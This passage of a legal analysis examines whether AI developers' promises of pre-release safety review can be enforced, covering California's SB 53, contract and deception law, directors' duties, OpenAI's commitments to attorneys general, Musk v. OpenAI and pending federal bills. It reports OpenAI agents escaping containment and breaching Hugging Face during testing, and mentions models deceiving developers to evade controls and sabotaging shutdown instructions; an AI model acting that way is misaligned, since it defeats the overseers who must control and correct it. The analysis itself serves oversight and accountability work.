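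The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

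The two sides disagreed about whether a trigger for safeguards had occurred; nobody alleged that OpenAI had skipped a review. A dispute over wording C would probably also be about whether a trigger had occurred. To win, the state would have to persuade a judge to adopt the stricter reading of a text that OpenAI wrote, and then perhaps to reject OpenAI's measure of autonomy. OpenAI's weakest point is the timing of its clarification. SB 53 allows a company to modify its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, and an explanation in a model's safety report is not obviously a new version or a justification. If the stricter reading was correct, the explanation would not excuse the breach.

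### Will the Attorney General act?

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the office appears not to have announced any action on the complaint, and no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

The Midas Project cannot take the case to court itself. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to sue, or even to answer a complaint, and New York's law provides only that its Attorney General "may" sue. State law would govern any attempt to force a lawsuit, but a judge would probably be as reluctant to compel enforcement as the US Supreme Court was in *Heckler v. Chaney*. So even if a company's framework contains wording C, enforcement depends on an official whose own power resembles wording A.

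SB 53 requires state officials to review reports of safety incidents, but not models. The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports of critical safety incidents from developers and "may review" those from the public. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, but this did not lead to such a review. According to The Next Web, which cites Politico, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

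A federal law could end state enforcement, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to establish a uniform national AI policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has continued to investigate AI companies. At the end of September 2026, he served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

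California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing dangerous models even when evidence showed that its safeguards could not contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, which suggests that even a state with subpoena powers may struggle to prove that no review took place. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

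The state brought its two claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The allegation about internal policies sounds like a claim under SB 53, though, since that law requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use. The state is seeking injunctions and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53 allows a $1 million penalty but no injunction against unsafe testing, which may be why the state relied on the older laws.

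## Can customers, shareholders or attorneys general hold a company to its promise of review?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a state can challenge an AI company's safety practices without using an AI statute. Other plaintiffs might use contract law, the rules against deception, company law or charity law. Legislators and judges developed these laws without frontier models in mind, so someone who learns that a review body never met has to base a complaint on a kind of claim that courts already recognise.

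### Is a published framework a contract?

A contract usually requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A company can make an offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), a company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Carlill used the inhaler and caught influenza, and the English Court of Appeal held that the company owed her the money.

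A safety framework looks much less like an offer, because it doesn't ask its readers to do anything in return. American courts have been sceptical about similar documents. In 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA passenger records for research on airline security. Passengers sued, saying that the airline's online privacy policy had promised to share their details only as needed for their travel arrangements. In 2004, a federal court in Minnesota held that the policy was a general statement rather than a contract, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it. In 2005, a New York court was more willing to find a contract in a similar case against JetBlue, but it rejected the claim because the passengers had suffered no economic loss.

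Suppose a bank buys access to a model whose developer promises wording C (the Panel will review each release that crosses threshold X before deployment), and the Panel never meets. The bank would have to prove that the framework containing this promise was part of its contract, but standard terms often include a clause making them the entire agreement. It would also have to prove that the model crossed X, that no review took place, and that the lack of review caused it a loss. Causation would be hard to prove because the Panel might have approved the model anyway.

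Employees have a somewhat better argument. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's highest court held that promises in a staff manual can bind an employer that hasn't clearly disclaimed them. But those promises were about the employees' own jobs, and a safety framework contains no promises of personal benefit to staff. Employers can also withdraw such promises. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let a telephone company end an open-ended job security policy for its managers, provided the policy had lasted a reasonable time and the company gave reasonable notice.

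People outside a contract can sometimes enforce it as third-party beneficiaries. Under *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a California claimant must show that benefiting people like her was a motivating purpose of the contract, and that letting her sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Someone a model might endanger would struggle to show this, as *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009) suggests.

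Wal-Mart's contracts with its suppliers included labour standards, and said that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection of production facilities" to monitor them. Workers at suppliers in China, Bangladesh and other countries sued, alleging that Wal-Mart had not monitored the factories adequately. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without taking on a duty to do so. The clause appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection". It set out consequences for suppliers that broke the standards, but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect.

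The Wal-Mart ruling weakens claims that rely on the word "will" in a corporate code. An AI developer would find it harder than Wal-Mart did to argue that it had only reserved a right to inspect, because it promises to examine its own product, not another company's factory, and needs no reserved right to do so. But most developers' frameworks, like Wal-Mart's code, set no consequence if the company itself fails to do what it promised.

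### "At our discretion"

Even a clause that is part of a contract may promise nothing. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a woman guaranteed her husband's debt, and the creditor said he would not demand payment until he wanted his money. He waited two years and then sued her. New York's highest court held that he had given nothing in exchange for her guarantee, since he had been free to demand payment the next day. Lawyers call a promise like his illusory. Wording A (the Panel may review any release) and "we will review releases at our discretion" have the same defect.

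Courts sometimes make a vague contract enforceable by implying a duty. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), the same court considered a contract that gave a businessman the exclusive right to market a fashion designer's endorsements but didn't expressly oblige him to do anything. The court implied a promise to make reasonable efforts, because otherwise the designer would have got nothing. A customer who pays for a model at least gets the model, so a court has less reason to imply a duty to review it.

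A promise can also be illusory if the company making it can rewrite the terms. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster, a video rental company, could change its terms at any time, even for disputes that had already arisen. A developer's promise of review is arguably illusory too if the developer can amend its framework retroactively.

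In late September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a pledge with President Trump that would be too vague to enforce. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the pledge is worded as a "joint commitment" and voluntarily holds the companies to "robust internal controls". A judge could not tell from "robust internal controls" whether a company had to review anything.

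### When a contract lets one side decide

If a contract gives one party discretion, courts impose some limits on how that party uses it. The leading British case is *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker, disappeared in the North Atlantic in 2009. His contract entitled his widow to about $230,000 unless, "in the opinion of the Company", his own wilful act had caused his death. BP's investigators thought suicide was the most likely explanation, and a manager adopted their view.

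The UK Supreme Court ruled three to two for the widow. Lady Hale said that a party with the power to decide something that affects both sides has a conflict of interest. Courts therefore imply a term that the deciding party will consider the relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones and avoid an irrational result, much as a minister must. BP broke this term because the manager never asked whether the evidence was strong enough for a conclusion as improbable as suicide.

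*Braganza* would help a customer whose contract said that the Panel "will decide whether a review is necessary". If the Panel never met, it considered nothing, and the customer wouldn't need to show that a proper decision would have favoured a review. The customer has a harder case under wording A, because the developer would argue that "may review" gives it a simple choice whether to use a contractual right. The Court of Appeal held in *Mid Essex Hospital Services v Compass Group* (2013) that the limits on contractual discretion do not apply to such a choice. *Braganza* also differs because BP would have had to pay if it had formed no opinion, whereas a developer whose Panel forms no opinion under wording A can release the model.

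Delaware law, which governs the incorporation of OpenAI and Anthropic, implies a covenant of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. A party with discretion must generally use it in good faith, but the courts won't add a protection that the other side could have negotiated. In *Miller v. HCP* (2018), minority investors complained that the controlling investor had sold their company without looking for other bidders. Their agreement gave the board "sole discretion" over how to conduct a sale, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, refused to imply a duty to seek the best price. A court would probably also refuse to imply a duty of review for a customer whose contract contained wording A. To win, the customer would need to prove that the developer disabled the Panel to deprive customers of something the contract plainly assumed they would get.

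### "We reviewed" and "we aim to review"

A company that misleads people about its reviews can violate the law on deception even if it owes no one a review. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

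The Commission has twice brought complaints about checks that allegedly never happened. In 2011 it alleged that Facebook had charged app developers for a "Verified Apps" badge while doing nothing extra to check their apps' security. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, which sold seals certifying websites' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it advertised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, but similar allegations would fit a developer that tells customers its Panel reviews every model when the Panel has never met.

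The Commission would have to prove that the company made a false statement that mattered to consumers, but not that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. The developer's best reply would be that people don't choose a chatbot subscription for the company's review committee. The Commission could more easily disprove "The Panel reviewed this model", which is false if there was no meeting, than "We aim to review our models", which is false only if the company had no such aim. The company can usually find an employee who did have that aim.

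Private claimants cannot sue under section 5, and the Commission decides whether a case is in the public interest. A first violation normally leads to an order to stop, and the company can face penalties if it breaks the order. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that the Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

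States have their own deception laws. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let an activist sue over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled the following year. In 2004, California voters limited private suits to claimants who had lost money or property, but the state's Attorney General doesn't need to show such a loss. CBS News reports that his suit against OpenAI alleges the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. The suit also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The assurance about oversight is a factual claim, so it is a stronger basis for a deception case than a statement of the company's aspirations would be.

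Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 on ten counts, including deceptive practices and negligence (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The state alleges that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time (Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). Deception is harder to prove when a review was rushed than when it never happened, because Florida would have to find a public statement that a one-week evaluation made misleading, such as a claim that the testing had been thorough.

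### Investors who relied on a safety claim

To win a securities fraud suit, investors who bought or sold a company's shares have to prove that the company made a materially false statement, that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because the truth emerged. Courts usually treat corporate codes as too general to support such a claim. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over violations of the company's ethics code, investors argued that the code had misled them about how executives behaved. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code is "inherently aspirational".

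A company may still face a fraud claim if it misdescribes its existing practice. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), a federal judge in New York let a fraud claim proceed over a "Security Statement" on the website of a software company that Russian hackers had penetrated. The statement described access controls and password rules as in force, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that staff knew they were not. The judge dismissed claims about vaguer assurances in press releases and blog posts. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial.

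The statement "We believe this model is safe" falls between a fact and an aspiration. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a stated opinion can mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says it believes a model is safe when its Panel has never met is in a similar position, at least if investors would expect that belief to rest on the Panel's view.

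A promise such as "We will review each model" is safer for the company than any of these, because it concerns the future. Federal law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if meaningful warnings accompany them, though not statements in an initial public offering. Where that protection does not apply, an investor must prove that the company, when it made the promise, did not intend to hold the reviews. The investor must also show a fall in the share price, and so has no claim over a missed review that nobody notices or that leads to no accident.

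### The directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders can also accuse directors of failing to supervise the company. The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Under the version the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either failure amounts to bad faith, which requires more than carelessness.

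In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder proceed with a claim that the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had utterly failed to monitor food safety. Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. Board records obtained by the shareholder showed no committee responsible for food safety, no procedure requiring managers to report on it, and no regular discussion of it, even though inspectors had been finding problems for years. Managers had dealt with food safety in the ordinary course of business, but the board had made no effort of its own to monitor the company's most central risk. A similar claim against Boeing's directors, brought after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, settled for $237.5 million in 2021.

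Catastrophic misuse of a model is arguably as central a risk for a frontier developer as listeria is for Blue Bell. But *Marchand* requires only a good-faith effort to create a reasonable monitoring system, and leaves its design to the directors. A board that receives a quarterly safety briefing from management has such a system, even if it never requires the Panel to examine a model. The duty therefore does not require any particular review or let shareholders demand one before a release.

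If the board had chosen the Panel as its oversight system and the Panel never met, a shareholder would have to show that the directors knew this or had arranged matters so that nobody would tell them. The directors of SolarWinds won a case on fairly similar facts in 2022. They had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, and the full board heard nothing about it for more than a year before hackers attacked the company. The Court of Chancery called this a poor system but did not infer bad faith.

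The court also stressed that SolarWinds had broken no law on cybersecurity. Large AI developers may be in a different position, because California's SB 53 makes it unlawful for them to breach their own frameworks. Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law, even when it would be profitable. If a framework contains wording C and the directors learn that the Panel is not meeting, they are therefore at greater risk of liability than SolarWinds' directors were. Under wording A, the Panel's failure to meet would not breach the framework, so this added risk would not arise.

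Only shareholders can bring such a claim, and they bring it on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They can request board minutes first, although Delaware narrowed this right in 2025. If the minutes don't mention safety, shareholders can use them as evidence that the board never discussed it.

### Can anyone enforce a public benefit?

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies whose charters name a benefit to society alongside profit. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the stated benefit. But under the same statute, directors owe affected people, including those a model might harm, no duty based on their interest in the benefit. The statute also protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement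 would approve of it.

Shareholders can enforce the balancing duty if they hold at least 2% of the shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticizes OpenAI's restructuring, says the nonprofit's minority stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so 2% of the whole company must be worth around $8 billion or more. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. The coalition mentions reports that OpenAI plans a public offering in 2027 or sooner, which would allow many more investors to enforce the duty.

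If the board had considered a review and decided against it, these shareholders would almost certainly lose. They would have a better argument if the board had never considered the matter, because the statute protects decisions and the directors would not have made one. Even then, balancing does not require a review, and the directors could argue that they weighed the public benefit when they adopted the company's general safety policy.

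### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's directors are subject to stricter terms on safety. In 2025, the company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Because its parent is a nonprofit and attorneys general supervise charities, the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. That September, they warned the board that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). They dropped their objections in October in return for a list of commitments.

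The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains four terms about the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee:

- The committee keeps its authority for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" behind the development and deployment of models.
- The nonprofit and the corporation will sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. The Attorney General must promptly receive a copy.
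- The committee may insist on safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this to a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would let through.
- The nonprofit will give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments, which Attorney General Kathy Jennings made a condition of not objecting to the recapitalization.

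The committee has broad power to halt releases, including those of models that pass OpenAI's own tests, and does not need the chief executive's consent. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role". But the memorandum sets out what the committee may do, and no clause requires it to meet, examine a particular model or decide by a deadline. On its face, this power is an example of wording A with a strong remedy.

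The approval right might be stronger. If the contract says that the corporation may not release a model without the committee's approval, the right works like wording D (no release without written approval), and a committee that never met would block every release. If the contract only lets the committee object, a release can go ahead when the committee says nothing. "Effective" and "consistent with current practice" could describe either arrangement. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which one applies.

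California's Attorney General can take a dispute over the agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both parties accepted. Neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent, which makes it much more durable than a safety framework, which OpenAI can rewrite by itself. The agreement sets no penalties, so the state would probably ask for an order to comply. Because the corporation that releases the models is not a party, the state would have to act through the nonprofit, which can enforce its contract with the corporation and remove the corporation's directors.

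Members of the public probably cannot enforce the memorandum, because it applies only to its parties. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that unemployed residents of East Los Angeles could not sue companies that had taken federal money to create jobs there and had not created them. The court reasoned that the government had made the contracts for a public purpose and had not agreed that individuals could claim under them. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Her office describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", and they cannot sue if she declines to.

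If the committee never met, the California Attorney General would have to prove more than that to win. He would have to show either that the approval contract required the committee's consent and OpenAI released a model without it, or that a committee that never meets has no "effective" approval right. He could also argue that the nonprofit's directors neglected their duty to the mission, which the memorandum restates. That claim does not depend on the wording about the committee, but the directors could answer that they supervised safety in some other way. The state filed a lawsuit in November, but neither of its two claims is for breach of the memorandum.

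The committee appears to use its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers the critic Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain welcomes the testimony but found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. Not For Private Gain also could not establish whether the committee knew, before the Hugging Face breach, about OpenAI's earlier containment failures.

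### How Musk v. OpenAI ended

Kolter was testifying in a lawsuit about older promises. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and donated about $38 million to it, sued in August 2024, arguing that the company had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit that shared its technology openly. He asked for up to $134 billion and the removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

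Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowed Musk's case against OpenAI before trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), she held that emails among the founders between 2015 and 2019 did not amount to an express contract. She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract, a claim he later replaced with unjust enrichment. She dismissed his false advertising claim because he had not relied on OpenAI's public statements, one of which he had helped to write. She also held that he had no standing to sue on OpenAI's behalf over its directors' conduct.

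Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), was more favourable to Musk. She rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, citing a case in which a donor who had endowed a UCLA professorship on certain conditions was allowed to sue when the university did not meet them. She left it to the trial to determine whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts or had given money for OpenAI's general purposes, which would not create a trust.

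The same ruling explains when a broken promise becomes fraud. Under California law, making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention is a false statement of fact. Musk had unusually good evidence that the intention was missing. In 2017, after assuring him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". A claimant who accused a developer of never intending to hold its promised reviews would need comparable evidence.

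On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The cut-off dates varied by claim, from August 2021 to August 2022 (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

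The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding or whether OpenAI broke them. Before trial, the judge ruled that a donor can sue and that informal emails do not make an express contract, but other courts need not follow a trial judge's rulings. These rulings would help someone who had given OpenAI money specifically to pay for safety reviews, but not a customer or a worried member of the public, because California limits such claims to the attorney general and people with a special interest in the trust.

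At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, said that a board could not accept this if it was true, according to Piedmont Exedra. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they made no finding on whether a review had taken place or whether OpenAI had owed anyone a review.

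## How would a review commitment have to be written to bind?

A careful drafter could close most of the gaps that defeated the claimants in these cases. Suppose a member of Congress starts with wording A (the agency may review any release) and wants a clause a court can enforce. Each change to that wording makes the clause harder to ignore but also has a drawback.

### From "may review" to a duty

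The clause first needs a trigger: "The agency shall review each model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations before its developer releases it." This adds to wording C a number that a judge can check. A threshold based on a model's danger would be closer to the real concern but much easier to dispute. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, recalls that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though, so the agency should keep its option to review smaller models.

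If the commitment sets a deadline, such as 45 days after the agency receives the model, a claimant does not have to argue about how much delay is unreasonable. But an agency short of staff can meet any deadline by running fewer tests, so a deadline encourages perfunctory reviews.

The clause must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that such a rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because an overloaded reviewer lets models through.

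If the clause instead bars release until the agency decides, an overloaded agency delays everyone, and an official can block a model by doing nothing. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. US merger law is similar in that companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days, and the government can lengthen the wait by asking for more information.

Written reasons give a judge something to review, as in *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, but officials then start writing with the judge in mind. A candid account of a model's weaknesses may also help attackers, so the agency must be able to withhold parts of it.

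A right to petition helps with models below the threshold. In *Julius*, Lord Cairns thought a power was more likely to carry a duty when Parliament had specified who could call for its use. The clause should therefore name who may petition, such as hospitals, power companies and state attorneys general. It should probably leave out rival developers, who might file petitions to slow each other down.

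Someone must also be able to sue. The Clean Air Act lets anyone sue the EPA for failing to perform a duty that is not discretionary, but adding a similar provision to wording A would achieve nothing, because A contains no such duty. Federal election law provides a stronger remedy. If the Federal Election Commission dismisses a complaint or fails to act on it within 120 days, the complainant can ask a federal court to declare the dismissal or delay unlawful. If the Commission does not comply with the court's ruling within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly.

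In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters challenge the Federal Election Commission's dismissal of a complaint because they sought information that, as they read the law, had to be public. A duty to publish findings on AI models might likewise help claimants establish standing. But the D.C. Circuit held in 2018 that courts cannot review a dismissal based on the Commission's prosecutorial discretion, so a drafter should specify the grounds on which the agency may refuse a petition. Any right to sue also brings litigation, which takes staff away from reviews.

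Finally, the agency needs money. Khan reads an earlier House draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main constraint to be hiring experts, because the industry can pay them more. Fees on developers would grow with the number of models, but they could make the agency reluctant to offend the companies that fund it.

With all these changes, wording A might become:

1. The agency shall review each model trained with more than 10^26 operations before its developer releases it, and may review any other model.
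2. The agency shall publish a finding, with reasons, within 45 days of receiving the model. It may extend this period once, by up to 30 days, if it explains why.
3. The developer may not release the model until the agency publishes its finding or the period ends, whichever comes first.
4. A hospital, power company or state attorney general may request a review of any other model. The agency shall grant or refuse the request in writing within 14 days, and may refuse only if the request presents no credible evidence of severe risk.
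5. If the agency misses a deadline or refuses a request on any other ground, the petitioner or a state attorney general may ask a federal court to order it to comply.
6. Developers shall pay fees that cover the cost of reviews.

Like wording C, this clause does not let the agency block a model that it finds dangerous. That requires a separate power.

If a large developer put the first three sentences in its own safety framework, with its internal panel in place of the agency, California's SB 53 would require the developer to comply with them. Because the developer can rewrite its framework, it would also need to add that any change to the clause applies only to releases more than 90 days after it publishes the change. But the developer then could not quickly correct a badly designed rule.

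### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, the most detailed bill in Congress, concentrates on the power to stop a model. It comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. This duty has an objective trigger, but the reports are due on a schedule rather than before each release, so a developer could release a model between reports. A new Under Secretary of Commerce "may require" an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

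Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce "may issue" an emergency order that suspends or restricts the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lapses within 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, and it lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A company that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

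Section 8 contains nearly every device in the rewritten clause, but almost all of them protect the developer:

- The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent.
- If the developer requests a hearing within ten days, the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has the burden of justifying the order.
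- The Secretary must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days, and must lift it once the developer meets the stated conditions.
- The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

Delay also benefits the developer. If the developer requests a hearing and the Secretary never decides, the Secretary cannot issue a final order. The provisional order then lapses, and the Secretary may not issue another one on the same facts.

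Only one of these devices prompts the government to act. If a verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it "shall refer the matter to the Secretary, for consideration of an emergency order". It must do so within 72 hours or it could lose its licence. But no sentence requires the Secretary to consider the referral, to answer it by any date or to explain a decision to do nothing.

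A lawsuit over the Secretary's refusal to issue an order would almost certainly fail. Section 8 sets out when the Secretary may issue an order but never requires one, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* courts presume that they cannot review a refusal to enforce.

A lawsuit over an unread referral has a slightly better chance. The claimant would argue that Congress would not require a verifier to send a referral within 72 hours if the Secretary could leave it unread, so the words "for consideration" imply a duty to consider it. But that sentence imposes a duty only on the verifier, and under *Norton v. SUWA* a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. The drafters did impose such a duty for a developer's request to lift an order, which the Secretary "shall grant or deny". A court would probably treat the difference as deliberate. Even if the claimant won,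 the Secretary could read the referral and do nothing.

The claimant would also have to learn of the referral and show standing. State attorneys general could opt in to receive verifiers' referrals, and a state might have standing if it could show a threat to its own hospitals. Other people would probably not learn of the referral. The Secretary must tell Congress about each order within three days, but does not have to report a referral that leads to no order. People whom the model later injured could not sue the verifier for carelessly failing to make a referral, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

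The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from another letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, if the government cited that kind of risk as its reason. It would also stop any other agency from acting on that ground if the Secretary ignored a warning.

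Adding one sentence would fix most of this: "Within 72 hours of receiving a referral, the Secretary shall issue an order or send Congress written reasons for not issuing one." The Secretary could still decide against an order, but could no longer do so by simply not responding.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Risk Evaluation Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to make rules requiring operators of the largest AI systems to be able to shut them down. A court could order the Secretary to issue overdue rules, because that duty is discrete and has a deadline. Ordering a shutdown is optional, because the Secretary "may order" proportionate action after determining that a covered incident has occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. The bill therefore covers responses to incidents,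 not review before a release.

Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails and the order stands, whereas silence under the FRONTIER Act eventually lets the restriction lapse. The bill provides court review only for the company under the order, so someone who wanted a shutdown would again have to get past *Chaney*.

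The bill's definition of a covered incident also shows how much a trigger can miss. Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

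Of the three, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, is the strictest about releases. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill tracker's summary, says that the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including model weights and training data. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

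The bill makes participation in the programme a condition of release, much as wording D makes a signature a condition. But participation covers only the developer's part of the work. If a developer handed over everything and the department never ran a test, nothing in the summary suggests that the developer would have to wait. To prevent this, the drafters could bar release until the department had reported its results, subject to a time limit.

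None of these bills had become law by early December 2026:

| Bill | Status |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July 2026; its authors are revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July 2026 |
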